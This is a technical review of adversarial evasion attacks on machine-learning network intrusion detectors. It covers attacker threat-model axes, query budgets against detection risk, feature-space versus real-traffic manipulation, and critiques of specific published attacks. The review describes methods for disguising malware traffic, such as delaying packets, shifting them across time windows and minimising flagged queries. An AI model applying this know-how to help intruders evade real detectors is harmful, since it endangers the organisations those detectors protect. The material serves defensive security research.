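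Blocking can mislead the attacker in both directions. Suppose a system raises an alert above a score of 0.6 but blocks traffic only above 0.9. The example flow, with a score of 0.7, would get through, and the attacker would take it for benign although an analyst already had the alert. Connections also fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose the system flags and blocks 10% of the attacker's test flows, and 5% of the others fail anyway. The share of failures that the detector caused is

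0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69

An attacker who attributed every failure to the detector would be wrong about 30% of the time. Repeating each test would reduce this error but use more queries.

The NIDS console gives more reliable feedback, but Apruzzese and colleagues consider access to it unlikely. They don't discuss copies of the alerts. If an organisation also emails its alerts to analysts, an intruder who could read those emails would learn some of the labels without accessing the NIDS. The intruder might also see whether anyone was investigating, which would help with the first obstacle too.

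A purchased copy removes both obstacles during the experiments. Apruzzese and colleagues think that only skilled and highly motivated attackers would obtain one. They count it as a source of complete feedback, but that feedback is complete only for the copy, and the victim may have configured its own detector differently. A purchased copy is therefore closer to a very good surrogate than to the victim's detector, and an attacker profile should state which of these two, the copy or the victim's detector, provides the feedback.

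### How many queries an attacker can afford

Suppose each query has a 1% chance of prompting an investigation, and that the queries are independent. The chance that 20 queries all pass unnoticed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

and the chance for 300 queries is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

In practice, the queries probably aren't independent, because analysts may connect alerts from the same computer. If the risk of being noticed were 1% for each of the first ten queries and 10% for each of the next ten, the chance of sending all 20 unnoticed would be 32%, compared with 82% if the risk stayed at 1%. Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that uses such connections to detect repeated querying and blacklist the sender's address.

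Dependence can also help the attacker, because analysts who dismiss one alert as a false alarm may dismiss similar ones. Suppose half of all organisations never investigate alerts of this kind and the other half investigate 2% of them. The average risk per query is still 1%, but an attacker would get through 300 queries unnoticed about 50% of the time instead of 5%.

The risk of each query being noticed matters just as much. Apruzzese and colleagues judge that the few dozen queries in a botnet attack by Wu and colleagues are unlikely to make security staff investigate, but they give no figure for the risk per query. If each query independently had a 1% risk of being noticed, a run of 36 queries would pass unnoticed 70% of the time. At a 5% risk, it would do so only 16% of the time.

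Many attacks need far more queries than that. Zhang and colleagues tested five methods originally designed for images on three neural-network detectors trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The attacker could change 22 features, most of them related to timing, and learned only whether the detector classified a flow as benign or malicious. The table gives averages over the three detectors. The last column shows how long the queries would take at ten a day.

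| Method | Success rate | Queries per success | Time at ten a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 30.9% | 357 | 36 days |
| Opt-Attack | 26.1% | 9,496 | 2.6 years |
| Boundary | 30.2% | 29,793 | 8 years |
| HopSkipJump | 30.5% | 54,093 | 15 years |
| NES | 16.7% | 94,905 | 26 years |

The averages leave out failed attempts, so the full number of queries would be higher. Even with the method that needs the fewest queries, an attacker who ran a 1% risk of being noticed with each query would have less than a 3% chance of disguising a single flow unnoticed. These methods are practical against a purchased copy of the detector, but hardly against a live one that analysts are watching. Query counts also vary greatly between methods, so a better method could let an attacker achieve more with few queries.

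### Queries that raise alerts

These calculations treat every query as equally risky, but an attacker has more to fear from a query that the detector flags. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore count the two kinds separately:

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, and Q_flagged is the number that the classifier flags. Every query costs c₀, and a flagged query costs an additional c_flagged. In tests of existing attacks on an image classifier, the classifier flagged at least half of the queries.

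The title refers to a puzzle about using only a few eggs to find the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. In a building of 100 floors, halving the range each time takes about seven drops but may break several eggs. Going up one floor at a time breaks only one egg but can take up to 100 drops. With two eggs, a person can go up ten floors at a time until the first egg breaks and then check the floors in between, which takes at most about 20 drops. A flagged query corresponds to a broken egg, and Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to make fewer flagged queries, usually by making more queries in total.

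They tried one of these attacks on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original version needed 225 queries, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The new version needed 311, but the detector flagged only 79. They report that Meta restricts an account after seven violations. Under that rule, the attacker would need 12 accounts for the new version, compared with 25 for the original. An intruder in an office doesn't have a supply of new accounts and may have only one infected computer.

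Whether the new version would be safer for that intruder depends on how risky the unflagged queries are. We again assume that the queries are independent and that each flagged query has a 1% chance of prompting an investigation.

| Risk of an unflagged query | Original attack unnoticed | New attack unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 45% |
| 1%, the same as a flagged query | 10% | 4% |

The new attack is better only if an unflagged query carries less than about half the risk of a flagged one. This is a reasonable assumption for a social network, where users routinely upload harmless photographs. In an office, unflagged queries are still unusual traffic from an infected machine, and other defences may detect them. Some of the redesigned attacks also needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total as the originals, which would be impossible for an intruder limited to ten a day.

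This approach helps only with the first obstacle, because the attacker still has to learn the label of every query. An attacker who trains a surrogate on the detector's answers has to do this too. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that such an attacker needs examples from both classes, and so has to send some queries that the detector flags.

### A detector on the attacker's own computer

Apruzzese and colleagues contrast NIDS with the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, which they regard as giving attackers complete feedback. Anyone could build a web page, open it in Chrome and see whether the browser displayed a warning. In their account, the attackers couldn't read the filter's code but worked out its features and model through such queries.

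The original paper, *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016), describes a different method. The researchers extracted the model directly from Chromium, the open-source version of the browser, by analysing its code and watching it run. The filter was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. It had 2,130 scoring rules built from 1,009 features. Chromium stored the features only as hashes, scrambled values that cannot be reversed directly, but the researchers recovered 815 of them by hashing likely candidates and looking for matches.

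They then knew which features raised or lowered a page's score. After they disguised four terms in the text of one phishing page, its score fell from 0.9986 to 0.4591, below the warning threshold of 0.5. All 100 phishing pages in their test got past the filter after similar changes.

On the five axes, this attacker had extensive knowledge of the features and the model, so the result doesn't show what they could have achieved with free queries alone. Queries to the live browser weren't entirely private either, because Chrome sent the address of any page that scored 0.5 or more to Google's servers for another check. With the extracted model, Liang and colleagues could calculate scores without alerting anyone.

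Google's detector was deployed differently from a NIDS. It ran on users' computers, where an attacker could study it indefinitely, and a page that passed the filter there could pass it for other users too. The closest equivalent for a NIDS is a copy that the attacker has bought.

### Signals the detector gives off by accident

An attacker might also learn from a detector that never reveals a label. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, propose watching five side channels: response time, processor use, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. Their target was a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They made small random changes to traffic, looked for abrupt shifts in any of these signals, and used statistical tests to find which features had changed along with the signal.

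The tests identified four features: duration, bytes per second, packets per second and total packets. Ennaji and colleagues then made larger changes to them, and the detector's accuracy fell from 99.25% to 48%. Part of this drop came from false alarms, which don't help an intruder hide. The share of malicious flows the detector caught, a more relevant measure, fell from 97% to 44%.

An outsider could observe only some of these signals. In the office example, the attacker runs both the malware and the server it contacts, and could therefore measure delays and lost packets quite precisely. But these measurements would provide information about the detector only if the traffic had to pass through it. If the NIDS inspects a copy of the traffic, a busy detector doesn't delay the original packets. Processor and memory use are even harder to observe, since reading them normally requires access to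 the machine that runs the detector. Ennaji and colleagues don't explain how an outsider would get these readings.

The signals also probably don't reveal which features matter to the model. All four selected features measure how long a flow lasts or how much traffic it carries, and more traffic means more work for almost any monitoring system, whatever its model does with the features. Ennaji and colleagues count packets per second among the influences on processor use, but the p-value they cite in support is 0.24, above their own significance threshold of 0.05. They also don't compare their attack with one that changes randomly chosen features, so the fall in accuracy can't show that the side channels helped.

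The attacker described by Ennaji and colleagues sends altered traffic to the detector and watches for a reaction. This is a query with a very noisy answer, although they present the method as an alternative to querying. The attacker gets limited feedback if the reaction depends on how the detector classified the traffic. If the reaction depends only on the amount of traffic, the attacker learns about the system's workload but gets no feedback in the sense of this axis.

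## Manipulating traffic versus manipulating features

In many of the attacks described so far, researchers changed the numbers in a flow record and gave the altered record to a model, without producing any traffic. The malware on the office computer can change only its packets, and changing a packet usually alters several features at once.

Suppose the attacker wants the detector to receive a flow duration of 8 seconds instead of 2. The table compares editing the record (feature space) with delaying the packets (problem space).

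| Feature | Original flow | Duration edited in the record | Packets delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow duration | 2 seconds | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Packets per second | 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Bytes per second | 2,500 | 2,500 | 625 |
| Mean gap between packets | 0.22 seconds | 0.22 seconds | 0.89 seconds |

The edited record describes a flow that can't exist. At 5 packets per second, an 8-second flow has 40 packets. But only 36 gaps of 0.22 seconds fit into 8 seconds, which makes 37 packets.

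### From packets to features and back

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, define both kinds of attack in the same terms. Their own experiments concern Android apps, but the definitions apply to any object a model might classify. A feature mapping φ turns an object z, such as a sequence of packets, into a list of feature values x:

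φ(z) = x

For the example exchange, x is (2, 5, 2,500, 0.22). A feature-space attack looks for a change δ to this list:

minimise f(x + δ), subject to δ satisfying Ω

Here f is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the class the attacker wants. If a model gives the example flow 0.7 for "malicious" and 0.3 for "benign", f is 0.4, and an attacker who wants "benign" needs f to fall below zero. Ω is the set of limits on the features, for example that one feature may increase but not decrease.

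A solution to this problem is only a list of numbers. The attacker still has to find packets z′ that produce it, so that φ(z′) = x + δ. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem, and it usually has no direct solution. Some lists, like the edited record above, match no packets, while others match many different sequences. For example, ten packets sent over 2 seconds have the same four feature values whether they are evenly spaced or sent in two bursts, so the values don't determine when to send each packet.

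Images are easier to attack than network traffic because an attacker can follow the gradient from the model's score back to the pixels. This requires a smooth mapping from input to features, and a flow meter's mapping from packets to features isn't smooth. The packet count rises in whole steps, and a pause slightly longer than the meter's time limit splits one record into two. The attacker therefore has to search for changes that work. Some methods change the traffic at random and learn which changes help. Others start from the gradient in feature space and look for changes to the traffic that roughly follow it.

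An attacker can find a real input with the desired features even though the mapping from inputs to features has no inverse. Pierazzi and colleagues inserted code from benign Android apps into malicious ones to give them benign-looking features. They only added code, so the malicious functions stayed in place. The altered apps evaded both Drebin and a version of it that other researchers had hardened against such attacks, and each took a few minutes on average to produce. However, the attacker knew everything about the detector. An app's author can also edit it freely before anyone sees it, whereas network traffic depends partly on the machine at the other end.

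### Four constraints on real changes

In this framework, a change to a real object must satisfy four constraints. The last column applies them to the office computer.

| Constraint | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker has a way to make the change | The malware can delay its own packets but can't make the network faster |
| Preserved semantics | The changed object still does what the attacker needs | The server still receives the whole message before it closes the connection |
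| Plausibility | The changed object looks genuine to a person who inspects it | An analyst who opens the recorded packets sees nothing odd |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Ordinary processing doesn't undo the change | No gateway removes the extra bytes that the malware added to its packets |

Judging plausibility usually requires a person, but researchers can partly automate the check on semantics. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues count semantics as preserved if the original and the changed version both pass a chosen set of tests. The claim that an attack "still works" is only as strong as those tests. For network traffic, a test might confirm that the server received the same message, but it would not show whether an attack that depends on speed still works unless it also measured the time.

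Published attacks on Android detectors show that a change can satisfy one constraint and violate another. One attack added entries to an app's manifest, such as permissions the app never used. This preserved the app's behaviour, but a simple check for unused permissions could remove the entries before they reached the model. Another attack left traces that defenders could find without any machine learning.

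These constraints are stricter than Ω. Some, like plausibility to a human reader, may not correspond to any feature. A feature-space attack can therefore satisfy every limit its designer set and still have no counterpart in traffic.

### Side effects that help or hurt

When the malware delays its packets to raise the duration, three other features change too. Pierazzi and colleagues call such changes side-effect features and write them as η. If T is the change to the real object, the model receives

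φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

In the example, the intended change δ is (6, 0, 0, 0), and the side effect η is (0, −3.75, −1,875, 0.67). The side effect arises because the malware has to send the same ten packets to deliver its message.

Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can move the score in either direction. The two-feature model used earlier calculates

score = 0.56 − 0.5d + 0.6r

from the scaled duration d and the scaled packet rate r. It gives the original flow 0.70. Editing only the duration lowers this to 0.67, which still raises an alert at a threshold of 0.6. Delaying the packets lowers it to 0.56, and the alert disappears. Most of the fall comes from the side effect on the packet rate.

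A different model might treat slow flows as suspicious:

score = 0.86 − 0.5d − 0.6r

This model also scores the original flow 0.70 and the edited record 0.67, but it scores the delayed packets 0.78. An attacker who tested only the edited record would see no difference between the two models, although the same delay evades one and raises the other's score.

Feature-space results therefore don't always exaggerate what an attacker can achieve by manipulating traffic. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that side effects can never improve on the *strongest* attack that Ω allows, provided that Ω includes everything that is possible for real objects. Editing the duration alone was far from the strongest possible attack on the first model, so the side effect could still help.

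### Which features an attacker can change

Suciu and colleagues use the term "leverage" for the features an attacker can change. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* proposes a way to identify them. It assumes that the attacker controls the source of a flow, and it sorts features into three groups. The attacker's machine determines the directly controllable features, such as the bytes it sends. Indirectly controllable features summarise many flows, and the attacker can influence them by behaving differently for a while. The other endpoint, the network or the monitoring system determines the uncontrollable features, such as the bytes sent in reply.

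| Dataset | Directly controllable | Indirectly controllable | Uncontrollable | Share directly controllable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 20 | 9 | 12 | 49% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 15 | 11 | 15 | 37% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 56% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 | 32 | 25 | 30% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 | 32 | 24 | 33% |

On these figures, an attack that changes every feature requires about two to three times as much control as the sender of a flow has directly.

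The definition of the middle group does not fit some of its listed examples well. The gaps between packets and the transmission rate describe a single flow, so the malware in the office example could change both by delaying one exchange, without altering its behaviour over many flows. The paper later describes the group instead as totals and averages that combine both directions of a flow, which fits these examples better.

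The third group depends on who runs the other endpoint. The table compares malware that contacts the attacker's own server with malware that contacts someone else's.

| Feature | Group in the taxonomy | Attacker runs the server | Someone else runs the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent by the office computer | Direct | Can change | Can change |
| Bytes sent in reply | Uncontrollable | Can change | Can influence by asking for something else |
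| Response time | Uncontrollable | Can lengthen, but not below the network's own delay | Mostly out of reach |
| Mean gap between packets | Indirect | Can change, along with the duration and rates | Can change in part, by delaying the computer's own packets |

An attacker who controls both ends of a connection can manipulate the traffic more than the taxonomy accounts for, and even one who controls a single end has some influence over the replies. The grouping is a sensible default for an attacker who controls only the sender, but it must be redone for other situations.

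Features also depend on each other, which the taxonomy leaves out. In the paper's experiments, the attack changes only directly controllable features and holds the rest fixed. Suppose the malware's ten packets contain 5,000 bytes, an average of 500 each. If the attack doubles only the bytes and leaves the average at 500, the record is as impossible as the edited one above. The paper acknowledges this limitation. Its reported violation rate of 0% means only that the attack never changed a feature it was supposed to hold fixed.

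The paper does measure the effect of ignoring one rule, that packet counts and similar features must be whole numbers. The attack could set them to fractions. Rounding the altered values in the NSL-KDD tests lowered the success rate by 3.6% for changes of up to 5% of a feature's range, and by 22% to 26% for changes of 15% or more. So a substantial share of the successes with large changes relied on fractional packets or bytes. The effect of also enforcing the relationships between features is unknown.

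### Between edited numbers and live traffic

The two levels of the manipulation-depth axis leave out several intermediate steps.

| Depth | What the researcher changes | What can still be unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained vectors | Any feature value | Everything |
| Constrained vectors | Some feature values, within stated rules | Any tie between features that the rules omit |
| Edited captures | Stored packets, from which software recalculates the features | The reactions of the other endpoint and the network |
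| Live traffic | Packets sent over a working network | The test network, if it differs from the victim's |

PLAA and the attacks by Han and colleagues belong near the third step, since both change packets and then recalculate the features. Each step removes some impossible results but takes more effort. Studies at neighbouring steps can look alike from their abstracts.

In *NetDiffuser*, Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) work with constrained vectors. They aim to alter flow records so that they still resemble real ones closely enough to pass a filter for adversarial inputs. Their attacker has full access to the detector's model. Their program first chooses to change the features that depend least on the others. It selects 16 of 39 features in one dataset, 30 of 77 in another and 27 of 78 in a third.

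It then uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time. The program adds noise to a real flow record, and the diffusion model removes it in steps. After each step, the program slightly adjusts the chosen features in a direction that misleads the detector. Only these deliberate adjustments are limited to the chosen features, because the noise removal operates on the whole record.

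The choice of features rests on correlation, which is a weak test of whether they are independent. One of the examples that Kumar and colleagues give is the minimum size of outgoing packets, which they treat as largely independent of the mean size. The two may correlate weakly, but the minimum can never exceed the mean. Another example is the minimum size of *incoming* packets, which the other endpoint determines. The formula for the distance between two features raises a further problem:

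distance = √(2(1 − r))

where r is their correlation. Two features that rise together perfectly have a distance of 0, and unrelated features have a distance of about 1.4. Two features that move in perfectly opposite directions have the maximum distance of 2. For a fixed number of packets, duration and packet rate move in opposite directions, so the formula can place them further apart than two features with no connection at all.

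The results also depend on the filter. The table shows the accuracy of one neural-network detector on the UNSW-NB15 dataset under the gradient attack FGSM, used alone and inside NetDiffuser.

| Attack | No attack | After the attack, no filter | After the attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 16% | 62% |
| NetDiffuser with FGSM | 89% | 66% | 47% |

NetDiffuser did much less damage than plain FGSM when no filter was present. It did better only when a program called MANDA first removed suspected adversarial inputs. Kumar and colleagues calculate their success rates after this filtering, and by that measure NetDiffuser beat the ordinary attacks by up to 30 percentage points. In this example, the detector also performed worse against NetDiffuser with the filter than without it, so the filter itself caused some of the measured success.

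The experiment provides good evidence that filters tuned to crude changes can miss subtler ones. It provides much weaker evidence about traffic, because Kumar and colleagues never rebuilt any packets. They show that the altered records are statistically close to real ones, but a record can be close to many real flows and still contain values that can't occur together, as in the impossible 8-second record, where each number would look ordinary on its own.

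At the next step on the axis, the attacker starts from packets. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) studies industrial-network detectors that divide time into 2-second windows and calculate features for each one. Suppose the example's ten packets are evenly spaced and the first leaves one second before a window ends. Five packets fall in that window and five in the next. If the flow starts half a second earlier, the split is seven and three. The detector therefore receives different feature values even though the malware sends the same packets at the same intervals.

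The "phantom state" attack moves packets across window boundaries by changing their timestamps in stored captures. Software then reassigns the packets to windows and recalculates five features: packet count, bytes, duration, and the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between packets. The attacker needs no feedback from the detector and no surrogate model, but has to guess the length and starting point of the windows, so the attack relies on partial knowledge of how the detector computes its features.

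The table gives the share of previously detected windows that the detector missed when the attack could move packets by up to one second.

| Malicious traffic | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed denial of service, DataSense dataset | 87% | 96% | 85% |
| Malware, DataSense dataset | 10% | 28% | 10% |
| Ransomware, ToN-IoT dataset | 6% | 41% | 6% |
| Distributed denial of service, ToN-IoT dataset | 0% | 0% | 0% |

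The first and last rows have the same label but behave in opposite ways. The DataSense attack holds connections open with a trickle of packets, so moving a few of them can change a window greatly. Ennaji and colleagues conclude that the attack works only when a flow spans several windows and has packets near a boundary.

Some of the highest success rates also include windows that the attack emptied completely. An empty window produces no record, and the study's main success rate counts it as a miss by the detector. This favors the attacker, because the packets have moved to another window where the detector may still flag them. Ennaji and colleagues therefore also calculate a rate for only the surviving windows, which better measures how often the model made a mistake.

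Recalculating the features should prevent the contradictions found in edited records, because any set of packet times gives a duration, packet count and mean gap that agree. Yet the study reports that between 3% and 48% of altered windows in two kinds of ToN-IoT traffic failed a check of these relationships. Ennaji and colleagues attribute similar failures in the other dataset to edge cases in windows with few packets. A fault in the check or the calculation seems more likely than impossible traffic.

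The altered packet times may be unrealistic. The published procedure moves each packet past its nearest boundary, so two packets on either side of a boundary could change places. Ennaji and colleagues state that the order stays the same, but no step in the procedure ensures this. They also tested whether timing checks would detect the changes. For one type of traffic, the altered flows passed all four checks 84% of the time when the attack could move packets by at most 0.1 seconds, and 34% of the time when it could move them by up to a second. The changes that confused the detector most were thus the easiest to spot, which illustrates the plausibility constraint.

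An edited capture is still a recording, so the replies stay where the researcher puts them. If real malware delayed a request, the reply would also arrive later, and the server might resend the request's acknowledgement or give up. An attacker working with live traffic also can't revise packets that have already left. Ennaji and colleagues describe a 2022 attack by Tan and colleagues that addresses this problem by predicting a flow's features while the flow is still in progress.

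Industrial detectors also provide a hard case for the axis, because some of them take sensor readings as input, such as the water level in a tank. An attacker who controls the sensor can report a false level, and the model receives the same number that the packet carries. This attack belongs in the problem space because the attacker changes what a real device sends and never touches the detector, even though the effect resembles editing a feature. The inverse mapping is trivial here, although the false reading still has to fit the readings from other sensors. The level of the attack depends on where the attacker makes the change, and a single number can be changed in either place.

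### Whether feature-space results are useless

Most attackers can't edit a detector's records, so some researchers doubt that experiments in feature space reveal anything about security. *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues, 2025) applied two popular attacks to normal and denial-of-service traffic. It suggests that the errors in such experiments may come from distorting the traffic classes rather than from real weaknesses in the detector, and concludes that researchers should treat lessons from feature-space attacks with "extreme caution".

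For example, suppose a record of a denial-of-service flood shows 10,000 packets per second, and an evasion attack changes this to 10. If the detector then classifies the record as benign, the experiment counts this as a successful evasion. But a computer that sends 10 packets per second isn't flooding anyone, so the detector has classified the new record correctly. The change violates preserved semantics because the record no longer describes an attack.

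This criticism is most convincing for attacks that depend on traffic volume. The malware on the office computer, by contrast, can deliver its message in 8 seconds as well as in 2, so a slower flow is still malicious. Catillo and colleagues present their findings as an initial warning, and two attacks on one kind of malicious traffic can't show how common the problem is. But their warning is a reason to check whether the altered record in any feature-space result still describes an attack.

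Pierazzi and colleagues prove that no real object can fool the model unless a feature-space attack exists within Ω. If a thorough search of feature space finds no attack, that is therefore good evidence that no traffic would work either. Proving the converse requires the much stronger assumption that the attacker knows real changes that can produce any combination of feature values Ω allows. This is nearly true for images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but not for flows.

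A failed search for attacks shows that a detector is safe only if Ω includes every change that can be made to real traffic. Experiments that freeze features such as the mean gap don't meet this condition, because real malware can change the gap. They can miss attacks that would succeed with real packets, as happened with the two-feature model when only the duration changed. Constraints meant to make a test more realistic can therefore make a detector look safer than it is.

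Feature-space examples might also be useful for defence. Developers can train a detector on adversarial examples so that it classifies them correctly, which researchers call adversarial hardening. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, could protect a model against realistic attacks. The study covered three kinds of classifier and seven datasets.

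| Classifier | Realistic attack | Time per realistic example | Time per unrealistic example | Protection from unrealistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Replaces words with synonyms | 0.7 seconds | 0.15 seconds | Partial |
| Botnet traffic | Changes traffic features within rules | 0.95 seconds | 0.12 seconds | Effective |
| Malware | Modifies program files | 45.3 seconds | 0.002 seconds | Little or none |

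Generating unrealistic examples can be much faster. At these speeds, 10,000 unrealistic malware examples would take about 20 seconds to generate, and the same number of realistic ones more than five days. But the unrealistic examples hardly helped the malware detector, and generating more of them made no difference. They did help with botnet traffic, but there the realistic examples would have taken less than three hours.

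Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by where the two kinds of example lie in relation to the originals. They compare the directions of the changes, and they also compare how far each attack moves a sample with a measure they call aggressiveness:

aggressiveness = distance from the original to the altered sample / distance from the original to the nearest real sample of the target class

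If an altered botnet flow lies 3 units from the original and the nearest correctly classified benign flow lies 4 units away, the aggressiveness is 0.75. In the botnet tests, the unrealistic examples moved about as far as the realistic ones and in similar directions. In the malware tests, they moved a much shorter distance and in different directions, so the detector never trained on anything like the real attack. This explanation is plausible, but three cases are too few to establish a general rule.

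The botnet result is encouraging for NIDS developers because it contradicts the view that feature-space examples have no practical use, but it doesn't extend to real traffic. FENCE, the realistic botnet attack, changes feature values while keeping them consistent with rules, such as the rule that total bytes must equal the number of connections multiplied by the bytes per connection. On the manipulation-depth axis, it works with constrained vectors, while the text and malware attacks changed actual sentences and files. Training on unconstrained examples thus worked best where the realistic attack was only one step away on that axis. Dyrmishi and colleagues did not test whether the hardened botnet detector would also catch altered packets.

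## How the axes depend on one another and what they leave out

The axes are defined separately, but greater power on one can give an attacker greater power on another. For example, an attacker with a full copy of the detection model can run it privately as often as they like, which gives them unlimited feedback from the copy. If such links always held, some of the 216 attacker profiles could not exist.

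### Counting the profiles

Two rules would remove most of the profiles. The first is that full knowledge of the model includes full knowledge of the features and gives the attacker an unlimited offline oracle, a private copy they can query freely. The second, based on a remark by Apruzzese and colleagues, is that a real feature-space attack requires full power over the machine-learning component. Apruzzese and colleagues don't count profiles, so the totals below are only calculated from their levels. The factors are in the order of the axes, which are training data, features, model, feedback and manipulation depth.

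| Rules applied | Profiles without full model knowledge | Profiles with full model knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 144 | 4 × 3 × 1 × 3 × 2 = 72 | 216 |
| First rule | 144 | 4 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 8 | 152 |
| Both rules | 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 1 = 72 | 8 | 80 |

The first rule fails when an attacker has a model without knowing everything that goes into it. The researchers who extracted Chrome's phishing filter, for example, could not identify all its features. Suciu and colleagues mention another possible exception. An attacker who trains a model on the victim's behalf would normally see everything, but newer training frameworks might hide the training set and the features from that attacker. Without the part of the rule about features, 168 profiles would remain instead of 152.

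The part about feedback is sounder. In *SoK*, a study of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) say that one source of information dominates another if an attacker can efficiently compute the second from the first. A model's parameters dominate its scores, and its scores dominate its labels, since the label is the class with the highest score.

An attacker who steals a network intrusion detector's parameters can test feature values on a copy without querying the deployed detector. The attacker can't necessarily test packets this way, because unlike an image model, which can take pixels directly, the copy needs the flow meter and preprocessing to turn traffic into feature values.

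The poisoning attack by Li and colleagues is a counterexample to the second rule. Apruzzese and colleagues classify it as a feature-space attack, although the attacker knows nothing about the model's internal configuration. If an organisation stores its training data as flow records, anyone who can edit those records can enter feature values directly. An intruder who controlled a router that produces flow records could also alter a flow's recorded duration without knowing anything about the model. The figure of 80 therefore leaves out some possible attackers.

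### When one attacker is stronger than another

One attacker is at least as strong as another if they are at least as high on every axis, and stronger if they are also higher on at least one. This order is partial, so some pairs of attackers can't be ranked. For example, an attacker who can only read the training data is neither stronger nor weaker than one who can only write to it.

Most pairs are like this. The 216 profiles form 23,220 pairs. On an axis with three levels, there are 6 ways to give two attackers levels so that the first is no higher than the second. The training-data axis has 9 ways, and the depth axis has 3 if feature-space manipulation counts as the higher level. Multiplying these gives

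9 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 3 = 5,832

Of these, 216 compare a profile with itself, which leaves 5,616 pairs, or 24%, in which one attacker is stronger. If the two depths can't be ranked either, the share falls to 16%.

Suppose one attacker knows that the detector uses flow duration but gets no feedback. Another knows none of the features but can query a purchased copy freely. Neither is stronger in both knowledge and access, and either could do better in practice. If the detector treats slow flows as suspicious, the first attacker might delay the malware's packets and raise its suspicion score without knowing it. The second would see the alert on the copy and try something else. But if the victim had configured its detector differently, the copy's results might not match the victim's, while the first attacker would still be right that duration matters.

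The second attacker could also use the queries to learn about the features. A profile therefore describes an attacker at one moment, and it should state whether that moment comes before or after the queries.

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) calls an insider who has access to an intrusion detector's model strictly stronger than an eavesdropper who has only recordings of network traffic. By the definition above, this is true only if the insider can get the recordings too. Otherwise the eavesdropper has data that the insider lacks, and neither is strictly stronger, although the insider may well be more dangerous.

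Partial orders of attackers are also common in research on security protocols. *Trust a Few* (2026) describes work in which a security claim that holds against one attacker also holds against every weaker one. By the same reasoning, a detector that withstood the strongest attacker would not need tests against the others.

However, this works only if the test uses the strong attacker's best attack. In principle, extra knowledge can't hurt, because an attacker can ignore it. But an experiment measures one particular method, and a weaker attacker may have a better one. Among the published attacks on undefended image classifiers that Fenaux and Kerschbaum compare, one that used only the model's labels succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 97.8% for one that used the model's parameters and training data, though the two attacks had different limits on how far they could change an image.

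Retraining may produce a similar reversal for a NIDS. elShehaby and Matrawy found that retraining weakened attacks based on an older copy of the model, but they expect it to have little effect on random changes to traffic, which require no knowledge of the model. A detector could therefore pass a test against the better-informed attacker and still miss traffic from one who knows nothing about the model, although random changes don't work consistently.

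### Power as knowledge and power as control

Apruzzese and colleagues define "power" as how much control an attacker has over the detection system, but then define power over the features and the model as knowledge.

| Axis | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Read access | Write access |
| Feature set | Which features the model receives | None |
| Detection model | Its configuration and learned boundary | None, since the scheme excludes attackers who can modify the detector |
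| Oracle feedback | The detector's answers | The ability to send inputs |
| Manipulation depth | None | What the attacker can change |

This matters when they judge how realistic an attack is. They call attacks that need power over a commercial product's model "quite unrealistic" because the attacker would have to modify the detector. By their own definition, the attacker only has to know the model. An attacker could get that knowledge by working out the parameters of a purchased copy, which may be hard but requires no control over the victim's detector.

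*SHERLOC* (2026), a study of how to infer an attacker's characteristics from observed attacks, separates knowledge from capability. Knowledge determines the model that the attacker reasons about, capability determines which changes are feasible, and the objective determines which outcomes the attacker prefers. The study also points out that the observed attacks may fit more than one kind of attacker. For example, analysts might find malware that lengthens its connections but never changes its packet sizes. The attacker may not know that the detector uses packet sizes, or may know but be unable to change them. Keeping the detector's use of packet sizes secret would help only against an attacker who doesn't already know about it.

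### Whether manipulation depth describes the attacker or the experiment

The manipulation-depth axis can describe either what an attacker can change or what a researcher changed to simulate the attack. Apruzzese and colleagues use it both ways. They argue that a real feature-space attacker would have to interfere with the conversion of traffic into features. They also advise researchers who simulate attacks in feature space to check that related features still agree and that no value is impossible, such as a TCP packet larger than 64 kilobytes.

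A researcher who edits a flow's duration may be using the edit to approximate malware that delays its packets. The assumed attacker then works in the problem space, even though the researcher doesn't. If the axis describes the experiment, the second counting rule no longer applies, and the number of profiles rises from 80 back to 152.

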